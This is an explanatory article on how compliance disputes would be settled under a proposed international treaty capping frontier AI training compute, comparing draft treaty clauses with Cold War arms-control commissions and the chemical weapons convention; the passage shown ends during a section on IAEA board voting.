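# Dispute settlement under an international AI treaty with incomplete membership

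## What a dispute would be about, and who might be outside the treaty

Under an international AI treaty, states would promise one another to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI. No such treaty is in force, though researchers and campaigners have written several drafts. If one were adopted, states would sooner or later accuse one another of cheating, and some of the states relevant to an accusation might never have joined. Dispute settlement covers the procedures for dealing with such accusations, from talks between governments to court judgments. Most of these procedures work only between states that have agreed to use them.

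A state that has accepted the treaty is a member (a "Party" in treaty texts). A state that never joined, or has left, is a non-member. A compliance dispute is a disagreement over whether a state has done what the treaty requires, including disagreement over what the treaty means.

### What members would promise

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and banning dangerous research. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that computers perform while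 they train a model. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and get it approved, and nobody could train above 10²⁴. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a lower ceiling of 10²³. By 2025 some 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ban would apply well below the scale at which companies were then training.

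Chips are easier for outsiders to count than calculations, so the draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. It requires members to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100 chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of its peak, sixteen would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why the threshold can be set at 16 without affecting most private users.

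Members would also have to track sales of advanced chips, let inspectors verify how the chips are used, and accept challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another member's request. Because companies train most frontier models, a member would have to restrain them as well as its own ministries. It would promise not to permit prohibited training "within its jurisdiction", in the summary's words, and would need a domestic agency with the power to enforce that.

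Other proposals draw the lines elsewhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found training thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. It recommends that, above a threshold, auditors examine the model and the developer's security and governance, and that a network of national AI safety institutes be able to pause the work if the risk is unacceptable. Such a treaty would produce more disputes about judgement, such as whether a risk was unacceptable, than one that simply banned training above a threshold. Under most proposals, governments would also revise the threshold regularly as algorithms improve, so a tribunal might first have to establish which threshold applied on the day of the training run.

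### An invented case

Suppose a treaty is in force that limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Member A accuses member B of running 2,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in a data centre in C, a non-member, and of using them for a training run above the limit.

The cluster is 125 times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. At the speed assumed above, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The chips alone would draw around 1.4 megawatts, as many ordinary commercial data centres do, so satellite images of the building would prove little.

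Governments already worry about this sort of arrangement. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry objected and warned of countermeasures. This dispute is about one country's export policy and involves no treaty, but the geography is the same as in the case of A, B and C.

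### Four kinds of dispute

A and B might disagree about the facts: whether there are 2,000 chips in the building, whether B or a company from B controls them, and whether the run happened. A panel of engineers could answer these questions from chip serial numbers, power records and computer logs, probably better than a panel of judges could. But the best evidence is inside a building in C.

B might instead admit to the computing but deny that it broke the treaty, which would make the dispute one over the treaty's meaning. B could argue that the chips were only running a finished model for its customers (inference) and that inference is not training. Scholefield and colleagues note that specialists disagree over whether a compute threshold should count only initial training or also post-training and inference. The classification can decide whether the computing is legal. For example, under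 the MIRI draft, 5 × 10²³ FLOP of initial training is lawful if the developer reports it and obtains approval, while the same amount of post-training is forbidden outright. If the operator is a private company from B working abroad, B could also argue that it did not "permit" anything within its own jurisdiction. That argument would work if the treaty covered only territory, but not if it also covered members' companies abroad.

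A dispute over access is about whether a state had to allow an inspection. Suppose A asks for a challenge inspection of the company's offices in B, and B turns the inspectors away, claiming that A is trying to obtain commercial secrets. Whether B was entitled to refuse depends on the limits the treaty sets on inspections, so a tribunal could decide the dispute without establishing whether the run ever took place. Such disputes matter because a state with something to hide would much rather argue about the terms of a visit than about what the inspectors would find.

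Finally, A may act before anyone has decided the dispute. If it cuts off chip sales to B and persuades other members to do the same, B can bring its own complaint that the sanction was unjustified. The MIRI draft would allow members to respond to credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence with measures ranging from trade restrictions to, in extreme cases, cyber or military strikes. A later review would assess whether any strikes were necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. A might fail such a test even if B was cheating.

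One incident can easily produce all four disputes, and they need not go to the same body or move at the same speed.

### Consent, and the state that never signed

An international court can decide a dispute between states only if those states have consented, whereas a national court can compel an unwilling defendant to answer a claim. This legal power to decide a case is called jurisdiction. (In the treaty phrase "within its jurisdiction", the word instead refers to what a state controls.) States can consent to a single case after a dispute arises, or they can consent in advance, for instance through a treaty clause that lets any member take any other to a named court. Lawyers call jurisdiction accepted in advance "compulsory", although it binds only states that have freely accepted it.

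The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, applied the principle to protect an outsider as early as 1923. The League of Nations had asked it for an advisory opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia. Russia was not a member of the League and refused to take part, and the court declined to answer.

Governments still insist on consent. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States declared the "principle of state consent" to be of paramount importance (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration was aimed at the International Criminal Court and similar bodies. That court tries individuals, so the declaration does not settle what the three would accept in a case between states, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write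 compulsory jurisdiction into an AI treaty.

Consent also determines which states have obligations under the treaty. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The United States never ratified the convention, but the rule predates it and binds states as customary international law.

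C does not have to declare the chips, open the data centre or answer A's letters, and it breaks no treaty promise by hosting the run. B is still bound by its own promises, so if the treaty covers what a member does abroad, B cannot use C's absence from the treaty as a defence. Article 34 also does not stop members from agreeing among themselves how they will treat outsiders, for example by refusing to sell them chips, as long as they respect any obligations they owe those states under trade agreements or the UN Charter.

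A could also ask the treaty's own institutions to review B's conduct instead of suing. In a dispute, one state brings a claim against another, and the result binds both if the procedure is binding. In a compliance review, a treaty body examines one state's record, and it may not need another state to make an accusation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a state can report its own difficulties in complying. A review typically ends in a finding, a recommendation or an offer of help. A state normally accepts review by joining the treaty, but a court also needs the state's consent to its jurisdiction. B may therefore have agreed to review but not to a court's jurisdiction, while C has agreed to neither.

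### Who might stay out, and whose absence would hurt

The MIRI draft would start as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other states join later, so its membership would be incomplete by design. In a separate post on non-members, the MIRI team gives several reasons why some states would hesitate to join. Monitoring is expensive, especially at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the cost, and this would burden small countries more than large ones. Companies would lobby against joining if competitors abroad could avoid the cost of compliance. A government that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may prefer to try.

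Most absences would be tolerable. The worrying ones would be those of states that have frontier developers, make chips or chipmaking equipment, or host large data centres. The chip supply chain depends on a few countries. American companies, above all NVIDIA, design most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, with the American company Micron, dominate high-bandwidth memory. The team argues that if these countries join, outsiders will struggle to replace chips that wear out or become obsolete, and the treaty can survive partial membership. The argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on which states join. The team concedes that it also weakens with time, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous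 project needs.

Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, poses a problem that no inducement can solve. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China, without which the treaty would achieve little, claims it as Chinese territory. Drafters would need to give Taiwan some special status.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO states and China have signed, while some states with "much less but non-negligible capability" to develop frontier AI remain outside. He regards this as the pessimistic case and thinks it more likely that members would press every state able to host frontier development into signing. Taken literally, NATO plus China leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, as well as all five countries in the November licensing rule. These outsiders would be weak in frontier models but strong in factories and rentable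 computing, which are what B needs from C. They could also catch up in hardware quickly, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke cites took around four months.

He also assumes that members cannot shut down one another's AI development, so damage to reputation is the main deterrent to cheating. If he is right, a finding that B cheated would be a large part of B's punishment, and it would matter a good deal whether states outside the treaty believed the finding.

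### What the United States and China have agreed

The treaty would suffer most if the United States or China stayed out, and as of late November 2026 neither has accepted any limit on training. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". Washington now calls the subject "super intelligence", while Beijing calls it "AI".

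Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Press coverage of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, leaves it unclear whether the promised exchange had taken place. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

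The Shenzhen talks added two announcements about AI but no written agreement. Bessent said on 20 November that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. He has otherwise said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

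The United States is reluctant to join partly because it fears losing its lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be before the United States could comfortably slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, better-drafted dispute clauses will not persuade the United States to join.

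For now, the two governments have almost no commitments that one could accuse the other of breaking. The military understanding comes closest, and its meaning could already be disputed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two sides have yet to decide which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

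## Negotiation and consultative commissions

Most treaties require disputing states to negotiate before they try anything else, and some require nothing more. Negotiation alone is the weakest procedure a treaty can offer, but it is also the easiest for governments to accept, because they cannot lose a case if they only have to negotiate.

### The dispute clauses in AI texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 29, members that disagree about the convention's interpretation or application must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". They can take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, where all the members meet, but only by mutual consent, according to the Council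 of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). A government can therefore keep a complaint about its conduct out of the conference by withholding consent. The disputing states also have to agree on any other procedure they use.

This clause probably wouldn't cover A's accusation against B anyway. The convention excludes national defence, lets members leave out activities that protect their national security, and exempts most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A secret training run could easily fall under all three exceptions.

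The convention is also not in force. It had 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's list of signatures and ratifications. Only the European Union has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. China has not signed and, because it took no part in the drafting, could join only after entry into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing members.

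A draft treaty closer to the subject is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the invented case, and would require developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP to show that they follow safety rules. Under Article XII, states in a dispute "shall consult together" to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

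The wording closely follows the dispute clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which the paper lists as one of its models. But Miotti's clause omits the older clause's call for an "expeditious" settlement, its mention of recourse to the treaty's own organs, and its option for the disputing states to go to the International Court of Justice if both agree. It doesn't mention treaty organs because they do not exist yet. Members would only promise to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency. They would also set up a hotline between leaders, report suspected violations and meet at least once a year in Geneva. Members could therefore raise complaints through these channels, but nobody there would have the power to decide them. The text is still a researchers' proposal, with no members.

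The newest agreement, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, establishes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, the founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July, including Iran and Vietnam.

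In November China became the first founder to approve the agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) said there were 38 founding members and that China was still working to get the organisation running. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* reports that Russia's government has also accepted the agreement.

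The agreement does not appear to be public. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. This press release includes no article on disputes, so it is unclear whether the agreement has one or what it would say. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, found that the project had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no published rules for making decisions. They also found that China intended to admit any sovereign state, whereas the Council of Europe's convention is for states committed to human rights and democracy.

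Georgia has signed both agreements, but the United States has signed only the European one and China has signed only its own. Even if both agreements entered into force, the United States and China would share no procedure for a dispute about AI.

### What a duty to talk leaves open

A promise to negotiate creates a limited legal obligation. In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice considered what such a promise required of Lithuania and Poland, which were in dispute over a closed railway line. It advised that they had to pursue negotiations as far as possible, with a view to reaching an agreement, but did not have to reach one. B would therefore break its promise if it refused every meeting, but probably not if it attended, denied everything and proposed another meeting.

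Neither Article 29 nor Article XII sets a date by which talks must start or end. The drafters could have limited each round of talks to a set number of days, as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did. Without a deadline, A cannot easily show that the talks have failed, and B can always say that they are going well. Under the European convention, B could even withdraw during the talks, because withdrawal takes effect about three months after notice.

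Neither clause brings in a third party. If A says there are 2,000 chips in the building and B says there are 200, no one has the job of counting them. If the talks collapse, neither clause provides a next step. A has to judge for itself whether B cheated and how to respond, and B will judge A's response in the same way. The MIRI draft avoids some of these problems by making consultation the step before a finding by the treaty's council.

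### How a consultative commission works

Two rivals that expect years of disputes over compliance can do better than occasional talks by creating a consultative commission, a permanent body where their officials meet in private to deal with such disputes. American and Soviet negotiators created the model in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Under Article XIII, the two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission to consider "questions concerning compliance" and situations that either found ambiguous. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, supported by diplomats, military officers and technical experts. The commission met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva, and neither government could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

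A government that saw something worrying put it on the commission's agenda and described as much of its evidence as it was willing to reveal. The other delegation took the question back to its capital and returned with an explanation, sometimes volunteering extra information. If the explanation was good enough, the matter ended there. If the treaty was unclear, the commissioners could write down a common understanding for both governments to follow. Otherwise the question stayed on the agenda. The commission had no neutral chairman, took no votes, and could not find either government in violation.

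It did well at first. The State Department told the Senate in 1978 how several early complaints had ended. In 1975 the Americans objected that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The next year the Soviet delegation admitted that it had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and it finished the work within months. The United States had put large shelters over missile silos during construction work, and it made them much smaller after the Soviet side complained that they blocked the view from its satellites.

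These problems were minor, and neither government had much to gain from leaving them unresolved. The commission and its successors were much less effective when one side wanted something the treaty prohibited.

### Three disputes

In the summer of 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one deep inland could also help run a nationwide missile defence. This one was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet commissioner said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and while the radar was unfinished the Americans could not disprove this by watching it operate. B would be making the same kind of argument if it said its chips were only running a finished model.

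The United States raised the radar issue in the commission that autumn, without success. President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union from January 1984, and Moscow answered with complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Progress eventually came from events outside the commission. Soviet officials let members of the US Congress visit the site in September 1987 and stopped construction the next month. Washington made clear that it would not sign a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed to demolish it without conditions, and in October he told the Soviet legislature that it had been an open violation. He added that the country's leaders had taken a long time to learn the whole truth about it.

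A commissioner under an AI treaty could also pass on only what his own side told him. Soviet leaders had at least ordered the radar to be built, but a government asked about a private company's training run may know much less about it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 led to a factual dispute. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States privately accused Russia of having tested one, and in July 2014 it repeated the accusation publicly. The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which had last met in 2003, did not meet about the missile until November 2016. It met again in December 2017.

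Russia initially said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington publicly named it as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but insisted that it could not fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher near Moscow. American officials did not attend, because a missile's range cannot be measured by looking at it. According to US intelligence, Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one, so that each set of tests looked lawful by itself. To prove this, the Americans would have had to reveal how they had tracked the flights. Russia had already deployed the missile when the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, six years after first raising the matter.

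New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, ended in a dispute over inspectors' access. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had met 19 times by October 2021, and inspectors had made more than 300 visits before the two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. The commission was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November, but Russia called off the session the day before.

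In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and by failing to attend the commission within the required time. The AI texts set no deadline for meeting, but New START's deadline did not get Russia to attend. On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty did not provide for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid but had no court or other body to appeal to. The commission never met again, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

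### Why great powers might still choose it

On this record, a commission looks like a poor way to deal with a determined cheat. But what the United States and China would accept matters more. Given the two governments' attitude to consent, it is hard to imagine either letting foreign judges rule on its most valuable technology, whereas they would give up very little by joining a commission. A body with two delegations would also suit MIRI's proposal to start bilaterally, and the new AI dialogue and incident channel could grow into one.

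Secrecy has advantages for such a pair. A government can admit a mistake in private and correct it without looking weak at home, as the Soviet Union did when it was late in dismantling missile launchers. An accuser can hint at what its satellites or spies have found without making it public. In an AI dispute, the evidence might also include chip designs, customer lists or a company's training methods, which neither government would want in a public court file. Permanent delegations help too, because people who have spent years arguing over what counts as training will need less time to understand the next case.

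Most AI treaty disputes might be of this manageable kind, because drafters would be writing rules about a technology that changes every few months, and companies will misreport chips and miscount FLOP without any plan to deceive. If so, the commission's successes in the 1970s are a better guide than the Krasnoyarsk dispute. They give only weak grounds for optimism, though, because those complaints concerned objects that both sides could see from space, so neither government had to take much on trust.

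The stronger objection is that negotiation can take too long. Six years passed between the discovery of the Siberian radar and the Soviet admission, and another dispute, over the 9M729 missile, lasted six years from the first American complaint to the end of the INF Treaty. The delay over the radar did limited harm because the radar never went into operation, but the delay over the missile gave Russia time to finish testing and deploy it. A forbidden training run is much more like the missile case, because the developer can keep the model once the run is over.

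A two-member body also has trouble separating serious complaints from retaliatory ones. When the United States complained about Russia's 9M729 missile, Russia complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire banned cruise missiles. Some of Russia's counter-complaints may have had merit, but with no neutral member to rank the complaints, each government could treat its own violation as something to bargain with.

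A bilateral commission also excludes other states with a stake in the dispute. The 9M729 threatened Europe far more than it did the United States, yet Germany, Poland and the other European allies had no seat on the commission and relied largely on what the United States told them. NATO's foreign ministers formally declared Russia in violation only in December 2018, more than four years after the American accusation became public. A US-China commission would leave most members of an AI treaty in the same position. If the Netherlands or Japan suspected either country of a violation, it would have to persuade the other to take up the case, and it might never learn what the two had agreed. The United States and China could also quietly excuse each other's violations while the other members continued to comply.

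### The data centre in C

Suppose A and B are the two powers, and A asks for a special session about the 2,000 H100-equivalents in C. A's commissioner gives the location and the operator's name but not the source of the information. B's commissioner has never heard of the place and promises to ask about it.

Talks between A and B could go well if the operator is a company from B that has hidden the chips from its own government. B has authority over the company, so it can order the company to stop, demand its records and give A a list of serial numbers without C's permission. C's absence from the treaty would hardly matter, and the two delegations might settle the dispute before it became public.

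A and B would still have to decide what happens to the hardware. If the company sells the cluster to a buyer in C, B is back in compliance, but the chips belong to someone the treaty does not bind. If A wants its engineers to inspect the machines before the sale, C has to let them in. C has no seat on the commission and may object to two great powers making arrangements for a building on its territory.

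If B's government ordered the run, the commission mostly gives B time. The cluster needs two weeks of computing to pass the limit. It could do about twelve times that much in the six months between two ordinary sessions, and about 150 times that much in the six years that the 9M729 dispute lasted. B could ask for better evidence at the first session. At the second, it could claim that the chips only serve customers and make its own complaint about a data centre in A. It could also offer A a tour of the building, if C agreed, after the run was over and the model's weights had been copied elsewhere.

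A special session within days would help, and so would a duty to preserve computer logs once one government raises a question. Neither would produce an answer if B's commissioner kept saying no. A could then go public, threaten to leave the treaty or cut off B's supply of chips, and the other members would have to decide whether to believe A or B.

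## Findings of violation by the treaty's own council

Under the MIRI draft, if talks do not resolve a complaint, it can go to an executive council, a small body of member governments that decides for the treaty organisation. Unlike a consultative commission, the council can find that B broke the treaty.

The draft treaty has two versions. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Scher and colleagues published the second that November. The complaint procedure, Article XI, is nearly the same in both, but the councils differ so much that an accusation could succeed under the first version and fail under the second.

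### From notice to finding

Any member can start the procedure by notifying the member it suspects and informing the council and the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff. The suspected member has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification. The complaint may concern a possible breach, an ambiguous situation or the misuse of "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage and strikes against dangerous AI projects. These grounds cover all four disputes that A and B might have.

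The draft does not say what counts as a clarification, so B could meet the deadline with one sentence saying that the chips in C belong to a private company and only run finished models. During those five days, the cluster could do about a third of the computing needed to exceed the limit.

If A isn't satisfied with the answer, it can ask the council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying" the concern. The council must provide any relevant information it holds. It can also tell the technical staff to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

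A can also ask for a challenge inspection, and the council decides whether it goes ahead. If it does, the state where the site is located has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. A and B must both approve the inspectors, so B could stall by rejecting names unless the technical staff already has an agreed list. No member has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

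The council may then determine that B violated the treaty. Article XI lists four consequences: the council can require extra monitoring of B's AI activities or restrict them, require B to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take Protective Actions. The first two are orders to B, whereas sanctions and Protective Actions depend on other governments being willing to act. The list is open-ended, so the council could choose something else. Article XI sets no deadline for its decision.

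Only members can complain under Article XI, and only about other members. C therefore cannot use it to object that A is spying on a data centre, nor can A use it against C. A's notice has to be about B's conduct, for example that B let one of its companies keep undeclared chips abroad. The inspection clause is less carefully worded. It requires "the nation" where the site is located to grant access, whether or not that nation is a member, but it cannot bind C, which is not a member. The inspectors could go through the company's purchase records at its headquarters in B, but they could not enter the building where the chips are unless C agreed.

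The council does not always have to wait for a complaint. The technical staff would collect intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers, and the council could propose an inspection based on their analysis. This would help a small member that has noticed the data centre but is afraid to accuse B.

### The votes A would need

In the September version, the council belongs to a new International Superintelligence Agency and has 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) each hold one, and the treaty's members elect the other ten for two-year terms, spread equitably across regions. Each council member has one vote, and ten must be present. *Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, requires a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the Director-General, but only a majority for challenge inspections and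 "all other decisions", which include findings of violation.

For inspections, the draft specifies a majority of the council, which is eight votes. A finding of violation also needs a majority, but the draft doesn't specify whether that means a majority of the council or of the members who vote. If only the members who vote count, ten governments could meet and find B in violation by two votes to one, with seven abstentions. The draft's rule for updating technical definitions includes the phrase "present and voting", and its rule for findings does not. This suggests that findings also need eight votes, but A's and B's lawyers would interpret the omission differently.

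Nothing in Article III, X or XI of either version stops a member from voting on its own case. If eight votes are necessary, the outcome depends on who has a seat:

| On the council | What A needs, September version | What A needs, November version |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 of the other 13 members | Every member's agreement, including B's |
| A only | 7 of the other 14 | Every other member's agreement |
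| B only | 8 of the other 14 | Every member's agreement, including B's |
| Neither | 8 of 15 | Every member's agreement |

In the September version, B's own vote helps it little. If A and B both have seats, their votes cancel out and A needs seven of the other 13. A recusal rule, which makes members stand aside from their own cases, would leave the same 13 voters, and A would still need seven of them. B might do better by having friendly members stay away, since the council cannot act if six of its 15 members are absent.

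According to the notes in If Anyone Builds It, the council is modelled on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That board reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, but the draft gives its permanent seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Netherlands and South Korea would have to win elections to join the council, despite their importance to the chip supply chain.

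In the November version, Scher and colleagues cut the council to two members, the United States and China, which may add others later. Challenge inspections need consensus. The draft has no separate voting rule for findings of violation, only a general rule that "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members". It does not define "proactive". A state accusing another of a violation could argue that a finding reacts to the other's conduct and is therefore not proactive, but then the draft would have no voting rule for findings. MIRI's summary describes the council as governing by "unanimous consensus", so Scher and colleagues probably meant findings to need it too.

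Suppose A and B are the United States and China, in either order. B can veto the inspection or, if one takes place anyway, the finding. A council made up of the accuser and the accused is hard to reconcile with the same summary's suggestion that it could serve as a "neutral arbitrator". No recusal rule could fix this, because A would be the only judge of its own complaint if B stood aside, and there would be no judges if both did.

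If neither A nor B is on the council, A has to persuade both the United States and China, while B needs the support of only one. The council may invite A and B to join its debates, but they have no right to attend. In the September version, every member at least has a vote in the Conference of the Parties, which considers compliance matters that the council reports. The November version drops the conference, so most members have no vote on compliance matters.

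In the November version, a declared training run above 10²² FLOP cannot start until both American and Chinese inspectors approve it, so a disagreement blocks the run. But if one government accuses the other of a secret run and they disagree, the run continues. The two governments would at least have better information than the ABM Treaty's commissioners had, because the technical staff must give both of them everything it receives or produces.

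### Borrowing from the chemical weapons treaty

If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* names Articles IX, XII and XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention as the draft's models. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the convention. All 193 OPCW members sit in its conference, and 41 sit on its executive council.

The draft's duty to clarify comes from Article IX of the convention, which allows ten days for an answer where the draft allows five. The convention also requires the answer to contain enough information to resolve the doubt and to explain how it does so, while the draft would accept an answer with much less information. Under the convention, if the answer falls short, the accuser can have the council ask again. If the doubt is still unresolved after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of the conference.

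The two treaties also handle challenge inspections in opposite ways. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, members should try to talk first "whenever possible", but they keep the right to request an inspection either way. According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. That is 31 of the 41 members, who must act within 12 hours, and Article IX bars the accuser and the accused from the decision. Under the AI draft, A would need eight votes, or everyone's, to start an inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force, is closer to the September version because it requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection.

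The draft's rules may be meant to protect companies from speculative inspections. The convention addresses these after the inspection, when its council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and can consider making it pay for the inspection. The draft has no such penalty and relies on prior approval and the yearly limit of 20, which would count justified and unjustified inspections alike.

The list of consequences comes from Article XII of the convention, under which the council asks a state to correct its conduct by a certain date. If the state fails to do so, the conference can suspend its rights on the council's recommendation. The conference can also recommend collective measures in serious cases, and it refers the most serious ones to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. MIRI's notes attribute the power to recommend sanctions to the convention's council, but Article XII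 gives it to the conference. A state therefore faces suspension under the convention only after two bodies have voted, whereas under the AI draft a single council could approve the inspection, find the violation and choose the penalty.

Under the draft, the AI council could also penalize a member by ordering it to hand over its chips, which is much more than most governments have allowed a treaty body to demand of them. Nothing in the test-ban treaty, for example, allows its council or conference to impose a settlement, according to *Article VI*, a commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

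Article XIV of the convention lets the council offer its good offices, urge the disputing states to choose a procedure and recommend a time limit. The draft similarly lets its council "recommend resolution measures". Like Miotti's draft, it leaves out the convention's option to go to the International Court of Justice. The text on the website Lewik shows that the convention's council and conference can also ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. The opinion would not be binding, but it might help with a purely legal question, such as whether a compute limit on training covers inference. MIRI's notes mention the court when they describe the convention, but neither version of Article XI does. A and B could still agree between themselves to go to the court.

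### How governments have voted

The IAEA board is the best evidence of how a council like the one in the September version would behave. The agency's inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its Director-General reports problems to the 35-member board. A majority of members present and voting can find a state in non-compliance, and abstentions do not count as votes.

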